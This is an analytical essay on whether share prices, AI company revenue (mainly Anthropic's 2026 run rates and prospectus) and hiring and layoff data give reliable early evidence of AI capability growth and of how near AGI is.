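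Competition can stop share prices from tracking capability even when interest rates don't change. If every developer can offer a model twice as good at half the price, customers benefit and the developers may earn less. The best-known case of good news about capability hurting a share price is Nvidia, whose shares fell after DeepSeek's cheap models appeared. Once investors expect a company to do well, even good news about its sales may not raise its share price. Constantin reports that TSMC's shares fell 4% in July 2026 after it announced record revenue and a bigger capital budget.

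Capital spending and share prices can therefore point in opposite directions. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors were worried about how much the hyperscalers were spending and partly because the chipmaker Intel issued a weak forecast. Anyone who reads high spending as a sign of confidence in AI has to explain why shareholders saw the same spending as a reason to sell. The simplest explanation is that executives expected customers to want more computing, but shareholders doubted that selling it would earn enough to cover the cost.

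Market prices also gave mixed evidence on 19 November, Anthropic's first day of trading. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price, while the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows because of worries about AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value that week. Ten days earlier, METR had published its estimate that AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. Investors may have doubted the estimate, or they may have believed it and still expected most AI companies to earn too little.

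Investors seem to have become more selective well before that. Goldman Sachs found that the average correlation between the share prices of large AI hyperscalers fell from 80% in June 2025 to 20% by December. News about AI in general should move most of these shares in the same direction, so the fall suggests investors were looking more closely at differences between companies, such as how much each was borrowing. A rise in one company's shares is now particularly weak evidence about AI as a whole. A simultaneous rise across chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers would be more informative, though a cut in interest rates could also cause that.

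## AI company revenue as a guide to capability

Revenue measures what customers have already paid, whereas share prices depend on what investors expect AI companies to earn. But until Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, outsiders mostly relied on sales figures that the leading AI companies chose to announce or that were leaked. The prospectus lets outsiders check some of those figures.

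### Run-rate and recognised revenue

AI companies usually announce run-rate revenue, which scales sales from a recent short period up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, as Ehsan explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). Recognised revenue is what a company counts under accounting rules for a period that has ended.

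Recognised revenue and run rate can differ a lot when sales are growing fast. A company that sells $4 billion, $5 billion and $6 billion in three successive months recognises $15 billion for the quarter, or $60 billion a year. Its run rate, based on the last month alone, is $72 billion. A company can report either figure honestly, but the run rate is calculated as if its best month so far will be repeated eleven times.

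Anthropic recognised $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, with $11.6 billion in the second quarter, leaving about $4.7 billion for the first. Second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $46.4 billion, close to the run rate of more than $47 billion that Anthropic announced in May. The figures are comparable because May is the middle month of the quarter, so its sales should be close to the quarter's monthly average.

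Run rate can also be compared with recognised revenue for the third quarter. In October an investor who had attended a meeting with Anthropic's leaders put that quarter's revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% (Vinn, 2026, *Anthropic’s Q3 revenue surges 45% to nearly $17 billion*). Anthropic's amended prospectus later gave $16.96 billion, up 47%, or $67.8 billion annualised. The run rate was about $65 billion at the end of July and, by Ehsan's calculation, $71 billion at the end of September. If August fell halfway between, the run rate averaged $68 billion over the three months, almost exactly the annualised revenue.

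Anthropic's run rates accurately described its sales at the time, and the leaked figures were accurate too. The main remaining problem is that a private company can choose when to announce a run rate, and will tend to do so after a good month. A lack of announcements is harder to interpret. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Anthropic's newsroom gave no revenue figures after 1 June, but companies preparing to sell shares usually say little about their finances.

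### Gross and net sales

Comparing revenue between AI companies is harder because the same sale can be recorded in two ways. Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud marketplace, an online shop run by a company such as Amazon, which keeps part of the price. If a customer pays $100 and the marketplace keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, which is called gross reporting. Under net reporting, it would record only the $80 it receives as revenue, but its profit would be the same.

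Under accounting rules, whether a company reports revenue gross or net depends on who controls the sale. A company responsible for delivering the product is the principal and reports gross, while one that arranges someone else's sale is an agent and reports net. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers itself the principal, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some sales made through partners such as Microsoft. An accounting professor told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions about which they are.

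In August, Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was about $40 billion. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would cut Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10%, which would still leave it roughly $19 billion to $21 billion ahead. This estimate is plausible, since Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, and a 6% to 10% cut would mean the marketplaces keep roughly 12% to 20% of those sales.

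Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites figures from The Information that put first-quarter revenue at about $5.7 billion for OpenAI and $4.7 billion for Anthropic. By August, Anthropic was about 60% ahead, but its models were not 60% more capable. Customers choosing between two coding tools will mostly buy the one they find slightly better, so a small difference in quality can produce a large difference in sales. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how far one developer's models are ahead of another's.

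### Did sales rise when models improved?

Anthropic's run rate has grown at very uneven speeds.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Average growth per month since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | |
| January 2025 | $1 billion | 23% |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | 26% |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 16% |
| Early April 2026 | $30 billion | 46% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | About 40% |
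| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | 14% |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | 5% |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | 14% |

The earliest figure is from InterCapital, and the July 2025 figure is from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's own announcements from April and May. The growth rates are approximate because Anthropic gave only rough dates for some figures.

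Sales grew fastest in the first months of 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled Opus 4.5's time horizon and many software engineers were starting to find coding agents reliable. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the biggest cause of the company's revenue growth.

But growth had been slowest in the second half of 2025, when models were also improving quickly. One likely reason is that customers pay little for an agent that usually fails, but a lot once it succeeds often enough to be worth supervising. Revenue can therefore understate progress for months, then rise suddenly. A sharp rise in sales may mean that models have become good enough for a particular job, rather than that they have improved unusually fast.

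The prospectus contains another sign that sales depend on new models. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that models released in the six months to 30 September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Existing Claude customers switched to the newer versions, and many would have kept paying for the old ones if there had been nothing better, so the figure does not mean that revenue would have been 80% lower without the new models. It does show that customers replace their models very quickly, so a developer that fell behind could lose much of its revenue within a year.

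Revenue also leaves out models that a company doesn't sell widely. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, although METR estimated that it had the longest time horizon of any model that spring.

### The slowdown in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The company's larger size explains only part of this slowdown, because the increase also shrank in dollars. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and about $5.4 billion in the third, the first such decline in its published record.

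An outsider who followed only this figure might have concluded that AI progress was slowing, when by METR's estimate it had sped up.

Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on how Anthropic's models compared with its rivals' in everyday use. Many people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If this is right, some of the growth Anthropic lost should have gone to OpenAI. Outsiders can't check that yet, because OpenAI is private and doesn't publish quarterly accounts. The explanation is plausible, and it would mean that Anthropic's sales slowed partly because AI as a whole was improving.

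Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use AI less in the third quarter, which covers the northern summer. Anthropic's 2025 figures give these claims some support. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reports that second-quarter revenue this year was more than 14 times that of a year earlier, which puts the second quarter of 2025 at roughly $0.8 billion. Revenue for the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, so the first quarter brought in about $0.36 billion, and the third quarter brought in $1.38 billion. Quarterly growth therefore fell from roughly 120% in the second quarter to roughly 70% in the third. One earlier summer is not much evidence, especially since growth rates usually fall as companies get bigger, but it makes this year's drop look less unusual.

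A shortage of computing power probably hurt Anthropic's profits more than its sales. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to computing power it bought under short-term commitments, which costs much more than its multi-year contracts. A company with enough capacity of its own would be unlikely to pay those prices. But Anthropic was able to buy the extra capacity, so it may not have had to turn many customers away.

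Lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, still far below 144%.

Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion, or 14%, in October. Customers returning from summer holidays would explain the rise, but so would the better models Anthropic released on 1 September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz had predicted that growth would pick up in the fourth quarter. A full quarter's results will be better evidence than one month's, particularly because October came just before a share sale.

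### What can distort revenue

Companies can increase revenue by charging less than their product costs to provide. OpenAI's operating margin in the first quarter was reportedly about −122%, so it spent around $2.22 for every dollar of sales. This doesn't prove that it loses money on each customer, because the spending includes research on future models. At the end of 2025, Anthropic similarly earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026 it was earning about $2.07, according to Tully.

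Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing roughly tripled as its sales grew this year, which makes subsidies an unconvincing explanation for that growth. If the company had been attracting customers mainly by selling at a loss, the ratio should have fallen. Some heavy users may still pay less than they cost to serve, since a monthly subscription has a fixed price.

Revenue growth understates how fast the use of AI is growing, because the price of a given level of model quality has fallen sharply each year. If a developer halves its price and customers use three times as much, revenue rises by only 50%.

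A few large customers can make an AI company's revenue jump or fall without any change in what its models can do. Anthropic's top five customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $8 billion. If one of them switched to a rival, Anthropic's growth could slow noticeably and the rival's would speed up. But Anthropic's growth this year doesn't depend on a handful of buyers, since more than 11,900 customers now pay it at least $100,000 a year, compared with just over 950 a year earlier.

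Purchases by investors are harder to judge. PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest sources of revenue. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper in April and that Amazon also sells Claude to its cloud customers. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years.

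This arrangement inflates Amazon's revenue more than Anthropic's. If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's computers, Amazon's cloud sales rise by $5 billion and Anthropic's sales don't change. Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much cloud demand would exist without the investment. Anthropic's sales through Amazon come mostly from other businesses, which have no stake in Anthropic. Amazon could still promote Claude over rival models to increase the value of its stake in Anthropic, but this would mostly affect Anthropic's market share.

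Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. On sales of about $33 billion in nine months, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These customers presumably paid because Claude was useful to them, so their payments are as good a sign of capability as any other revenue. They are a worse guide to future revenue, since Anthropic may lose such customers once it catches them, and its run rate can include their payments.

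These distortions are small compared with the growth. Removing the marketplaces' share and the rule-breakers' payments would lower October's run rate from $81 billion to about $68 billion to $72 billion, still more than seven times the unadjusted figure for the end of 2025.

### Extrapolating revenue to AGI

Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, used this growth in early 2026 to argue that AGI could be very near. The argument has two premises:

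1. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for three years, reaching roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025, and it may continue to do so.
2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.

If both are true, AGI will arrive between the end of 2026, when revenue would reach $100 billion, and the end of 2028, when it would reach $10 trillion. Larsen used "AGI" to mean the point at which AI research would slow more if the AI systems disappeared than if the people did.

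Larsen was fairly confident of the second premise and doubted the first, thinking that growth would probably slow at some unknown point. The conclusion depends heavily on that. Starting from the $81 billion of October 2026, revenue would pass three milestones on these dates:

| Growth per year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
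| Threefold | January 2027 | February 2029 | March 2031 |
| Twofold | February 2027 | June 2030 | October 2033 |

Third-quarter growth of 47% and October growth of 14% both work out to slightly under fivefold a year. A range of $100 billion to $10 trillion looks precise only because revenue is growing so fast. If revenue doubled each year instead, it would take nearly seven years to cross that range.

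The lower end of the range is already close, but Larsen's AGI doesn't seem to have arrived. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, so removing it would slow research by about 40%, probably far less than removing the people would. Critics also pointed out that $100 billion is modest next to Walmart's annual revenue of about $700 billion. One reply was that Walmart mostly takes a larger share of what people would buy anyway, while an AI company has to persuade them to pay for something new.

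### Bouchard's objection and the replies

Yarrow Bouchard, a writer who is sceptical of near-term AGI, objected in May that a trend proves nothing without an explanation of what causes it and why the cause will last. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. Another six years of growth at that pace would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, more than 24 times today's world output. If the world economy also kept growing at its past rate, its output that year would be far below that figure, so at least one of the two trends has to break, and a graph can't show which.

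Bouchard made the same point with Jersey Mike's, an American sandwich chain whose revenue has grown by about 16% a year. If that growth continued, the chain's revenue would eventually exceed the size of the American economy, but nobody takes this as evidence that the chain will invent AGI. Bouchard said it would take 30 years to reach that size. At that growth rate it would take about 60, but the mistake doesn't affect the argument.

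A related criticism is that the extrapolation is circular. If no company could earn $10 trillion without AGI, then anyone who gives AGI by 2028 a 10% chance must give such revenue by then at most a 10% chance. They can't then use the projected revenue as a reason to raise their estimate for AGI. One critic compared this to seeing a puppy double in size within weeks, calculating that it will become enormous, and concluding that it must be a mutant.

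Defenders replied that there is a causal explanation. Puppies stop growing at a known size, but AI could in principle do any work that people do, which is nearly all the work in the economy. As models improve, they can take on more of this work, and customers pay more for them. An AI company earning a tenth of world output would have to sell something useful to almost every industry, and a model with a serious weakness would be shut out of many of them.

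A critic answered that models only slightly better than today's might earn $10 trillion after spreading through the economy for another decade. A defender accepted this and narrowed the claim to a company reaching that figure by 2029. There wouldn't have been time by then to build products around mediocre models and reorganise whole industries, so the models themselves would have to be able to replace professionals. This version is much better, but it applies only if revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

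Others stressed how rare such growth is. Few companies have even doubled their revenue in a year after passing $1 billion. The closest examples anyone offered were Zoom, which briefly doubled its revenue every quarter, and the vaccine maker Moderna, which grew 2.5-fold in one quarter. Both benefited from the pandemic, and their growth then collapsed. Anthropic's growth has no such temporary cause, but the examples show that a boom can end with little warning.

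The best objection to another tenfold year of revenue growth is that Anthropic may not have enough computing power. One reply to Larsen estimated that its computing power would only about triple in 2027, so it would also have to earn roughly three times as much from each unit. Anthropic managed something similar in the first half of 2026, partly by making better use of the computing power it had. Repeating this would mean earning over $6 for each dollar spent on computing, while rivals are cutting their prices. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, which suggests the easy gains may be over.

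Price competition also weakens Larsen's second premise. Anthropic's prospectus puts the wages of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025. If AI could do all of that work but competition pushed its price down to a sixth of the wages it replaced, the whole industry would earn less than $7 trillion. With fiercer competition it might earn far less. AGI could therefore arrive well before any company's revenue looked large enough to suggest it.

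Bouchard is right that extending the revenue trend to 2028 adds no evidence beyond the growth that has already happened. That growth is still some evidence for AGI by 2028, but only to the extent that AI on course for AGI by then would have been more likely to sell this well than useful but limited AI.

### The $125 billion and $200 billion bets

Bouchard offered to bet small sums for charity that Anthropic's run rate would be below $125 billion at the end of 2026 and below $200 billion on 1 June 2027.

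Bouchard is probably right that Anthropic will fall short of $125 billion. Anthropic would have to grow by 54% in the last two months of the year to reach it, and repeating October's 14% growth twice would bring it only to about $105 billion. But a shortfall would not refute Larsen, whose trend implies $100 billion at the end of 2026. Bouchard got a higher figure by extending the trend from April, after Anthropic's sudden jump to $30 billion. Anthropic needs to grow by only another 11% by the end of December for its revenue to have increased tenfold in a third full calendar year.

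The $200 billion bet is a better test, because Larsen's trend implies about $260 billion by then. To reach $200 billion, Anthropic would need to grow by just under 14% a month for seven months, almost exactly its October growth rate. At the average pace of August and September, it would reach only about $110 billion. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. Bouchard is therefore more likely to win this bet too, though not by as much as seemed likely in May, when Anthropic's leaked projection was about $150 billion for the whole of 2029.

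Pessimistic extrapolations have not done well either. Cape Fear Advisors extrapolated the third quarter's slowdown and projected revenue of about $82 billion for the next year. The slowest of the eight growth rates it measured from the prospectus gave $193 billion. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed its October run rate of $81 billion, so revenue would now match the low estimate only if growth almost stopped.

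Kokotajlo's thresholds for AI revenue growth in 2026 are easier to apply. Fourfold growth would suggest shorter timelines, and twofold growth would suggest longer ones. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $20 billion, and the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $29 billion. Anthropic's figure for October 2026 and OpenAI's for August add up to $121 billion, slightly more than four times as much. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold while OpenAI's only doubled, so applying the thresholds to a single company could have supported either conclusion, depending on the company.

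## Hiring, layoffs and pay as evidence

Revenue shows what customers will pay for AI, and employment figures might show whether employers still need people to do the same work. But news about jobs often conflates three things: how many people AI companies hire, how many workers other firms want for jobs that AI might do, and how many layoffs companies blame on AI. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic employed far more people than two years earlier, but other American employers were hiring fewer young people for office jobs. Layoffs blamed on AI hit a record that May and had almost disappeared by October.

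### Headcount and pay at AI companies

Anthropic had about 300 employees at the start of 2024, according to Dario Amodei, and 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan. Its staff grew roughly 18-fold while its run-rate revenue grew about 800-fold, so revenue per employee rose from under $0.3 million to more than $13 million. AI probably contributed to this rise, since Anthropic's AI agents now work far more hours than its employees do. But software companies can usually serve more customers without hiring in proportion, and Anthropic spends much of its revenue on computing. Revenue per employee is therefore a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over.

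Total headcount also combines engineers with lawyers and sales staff. Job advertisements show the mix of roles, and a shift from engineers to sales staff would be more interesting than a change in the total. But an advert costs very little to post, and a company need not fill the job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

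Pay offers look like a costlier signal. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire leading AI researchers from its rivals, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that it had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief disputed this, saying only a few senior people could expect such sums and that they weren't signing bonuses. Altman was trying to keep those staff, so his figure deserves some caution. The New York Times later reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years.

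Outsiders can infer little from even the confirmed sums about how close Meta thought it was to a breakthrough. Meta's capital spending that year was about $72 billion. A researcher whose ideas got 1% more out of that equipment would be worth about $720 million, nearly three times Deitke's package. Any company that spends enough on computing can justify such pay, whether it expects AGI in two years or never, so an outsider who has already counted the capital spending as evidence shouldn't also count the pay. The offers may also have reflected weakness, because Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed that April. Fortune (2025) reported that by the autumn Meta was cutting 600 jobs in its AI division.

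### Would a lab about to automate research keep hiring?

Sceptics sometimes treat AI companies' hiring as proof that the companies don't believe their own forecasts. They argue that a company would stop hiring engineers now if it expected AI to do their work within a couple of years.

Continued hiring of engineers is weaker evidence against near-term automation than it seems, because a company can recover the cost of a new hire quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer costs $1 million a year, produces nothing useful for the first six months and then does work worth $3 million a year. The company loses $0.5 million in the first six months, then gains $2 million a year, so it breaks even after nine months. Hiring the engineer is profitable if AI won't replace them before then, so a lab that expected to automate all its engineering in two years would still recruit.

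Engineers may also be most valuable just before AI can replace them. If AI does nine-tenths of the work on each project and a person does the rest, one engineer can finish up to ten projects in the time one used to take. A company with ten times as many worthwhile projects would then need as many engineers as before, and would be willing to pay each of them more until AI could also do the remaining tenth, when their value would collapse.

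This reply assumes there is enough extra work to do. If the company had only three times as many worthwhile projects, it would need 30% as many engineers. An AI lab is unlikely to run out of ideas, but it can run short of chips to test them on, and it might then cut its hiring well before AI could do the whole job.

Anthropic still employs thousands of people, although Claude writes most of its new code. This may be because AI makes engineers more valuable for a while, or simply because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. Continued hiring is weak evidence, because a lab expecting automation in 2028 and one expecting it in 2045 would both be recruiting today. If a lab with plenty of cash and fast-growing sales stopped hiring engineers, that would be much stronger evidence of automation.

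### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The best-known evidence about other employers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its data to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms with continuous records from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and split them into five groups.

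Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Firms opened this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, and found that young workers lost ground in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the model. They found no similar pattern in occupations where users mostly treat it as an aid. This difference is the study's best reason to suspect AI, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce it.

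An observer watching only total employment or wages would have missed the change among workers aged 22 to 25, who make up less than a tenth of the sample. Total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

The gap has not tracked capability closely either. It grew by almost half a percentage point a month to reach 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, then grew slightly more slowly to reach 19% over the next 11 months, even though coding agents became far more reliable in that time. Employers may need longer to change their plans. Only 25% of American workplaces used AI by late 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

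### Interest rates, overhiring and education

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for projects that pay off years later, so firms may hire fewer people to work on them. Many firms had also overhired during the pandemic. These firms can shrink by not replacing people who leave, which hurts people looking for a first job most.

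Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
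| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost nothing, but the measure used for that row is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods, so it could miss an effect on office jobs.

Adjusting for education matters much more, but the adjustment is hard to interpret. Generative AI may be best at replacing the written, teachable knowledge that people learn at university, in which case adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's real effect. Or the pandemic may have damaged graduates' skills, and without the adjustment that damage would be mistaken for an effect of AI. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gap of about 19 points to a small advantage for exposed jobs.

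Overhiring explains part of the fall but probably not all of it. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018–2019. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level, and it kept falling for more than three years after the pandemic gains were gone. Leaving out technology firms or computer jobs makes little difference.

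More worryingly, the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a government survey, where the margin of error included zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as proof that AI caused the decline. The direction of the gap is safer to quote than the 19%.

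### Missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US looked at white-collar workers of all ages. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the gap comes from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

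The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on that assumed path. It averages about 215,000 jobs a year over the seven years since 2019, so there would be no shortfall if normal growth had slowed by that much for some other reason. The researchers themselves mention interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible reasons.

The timing also suggests that AI did not start the decline. Employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). ChatGPT came out that month, and no employer could have replaced many people with it by then. Output in these industries kept growing as employment fell, so weak demand is a less likely cause. But either AI or overhiring could explain this pattern, because a firm with too many staff can also cut jobs without producing less.

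Figures from other countries are just as mixed. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people were also leaving permanent jobs, and firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that the French jobs that are easiest to do from home are also the easiest to automate. This makes it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

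Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 Head Topics report. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider problem for young people. In Sweden, young workers lost ground in fields exposed to AI while older workers gained, but Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy.

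Norway is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that AI is the main reason for weak youth hiring. In 2025, 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average. If that claim were true, the effect should have appeared there early. Norwegian SciTech News (2026) reports that researchers using three methods found no evidence that AI made young workers particularly vulnerable.

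### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. That is about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in a normal month. The count includes a job only if the company announced layoffs and named AI as the reason, so it is partly a measure of rhetoric.

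The reasons employers give for job cuts can change sharply within months. Lichtenberg reports that American employers cited AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In October they cited it for 1,265. A few large announcements can dominate a month's total, but AI did not become less able to replace people over those five months. METR's estimates suggest that it was improving unusually fast. "Market and economic conditions" has since become the most common reason companies give for this year's cuts.

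A company with falling sales has a motive to blame layoffs on AI, since "we are becoming more efficient" sounds better to investors than "customers are leaving". Layoffs presented as restructuring used to lift share prices, while layoffs blamed on weak sales hurt them. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) describes Goldman research showing that this had changed by late 2025. Shares were then falling by an average of 2% after layoff announcements, even when the company said it was automating the work. AI-attributed cuts reached their record five months later, so a hope of pleasing shareholders can't be the whole explanation.

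Some companies may be cutting jobs to pay for AI rather than because AI can do the work. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those roles was going to AI. Companies can truthfully attribute such layoffs to AI, but the layoffs are evidence of capital spending rather than of what AI can do.

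Whether a layoff is attributed to AI can depend on who is explaining it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned in 2025 that AI would let the company manage with fewer employees. When Amazon cut 14,000 jobs that October, many people took this as the warning coming true, but Jassy told analysts that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least".

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further, then partly reversed course. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. It had largely stopped hiring, and its workforce shrank from about 5,500 to about 3,400 in two years. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing on cost had lowered the quality of service, and that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna was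 preparing to go public for much of this period, which gave it a reason to advertise its efficiency. But it kept using the assistant and did not rebuild its old workforce, so the episode is better evidence that Klarna exaggerated what the assistant could do than that the assistant was useless.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia completely reversed its job cuts, though they were much smaller. In July 2025 it said it no longer needed 45 call-centre staff because a voice bot was reducing calls. Their union replied that calls were rising and managers were answering phones. The bank apologised in August and let the staff keep their jobs. Both cases involve AI from 2025 or earlier, and today's models might well do better.

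Claims that AI is behind job cuts still carry some information. Goldman economist Ronnie Walker found that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others, but found no link between AI exposure and jobs across the whole economy (Fortune, 2025). When Goldman surveyed its own investment bankers in autumn 2025, they said that 11% of their clients were cutting staff because of AI (Fortune, 2025). The figure was 31% in technology, media and communications, where AI tools were more advanced.

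The 208,000 figure could also understate AI's effect, because it leaves out jobs that companies chose not to fill. In June, Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the average number of layoffs attributed to it. AI also creates jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, but those jobs will end when the building boom does.

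### Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period began in May 2026 and runs until May 2030.

So far, unemployment has not moved in the direction he described. It was about 4.2% when he spoke and 4.0% in November 2026. Reaching 10% would mean about 10 million more Americans out of work. The job market is weak, and payrolls fell by 6,000 in November when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. But employers have mostly slowed hiring rather than laid off many people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses from AI in payroll data up to June.

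Entry-level jobs come closer to his forecast. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, an imperfect proxy for those jobs, had fallen by about 11% in 43 months. At that pace, it would be down about 23% by May 2030. For his forecast to hold, it would have to fall about three times as fast from now on to be down by half by then, and AI would have to be the cause.

That is possible, because AI capability is improving faster than it was when Amodei made the forecast, and American firms have adopted AI slightly faster than they expected six months earlier. The effect may also be spreading. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman described the effect in August as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late October saw signs of it in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

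One of his two predictions could come true without the other. If employers stop offering entry-level office jobs, graduates may take other work or stay in education, and the unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for a job. Soto and colleagues therefore also track the share of young people who are either working or looking for work.

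## Which signals move early enough to warn

Hiring figures can confirm that AI has changed a job, but they come too late to warn anyone. A warning's lead time runs from the day outsiders can read the signal to the day of the event. If a signal moves eight months before a jump in capability, but statisticians take three months to publish it, the lead time is five months. That might be enough for a government to arrange tests of a new model, but not to pass a law about it.

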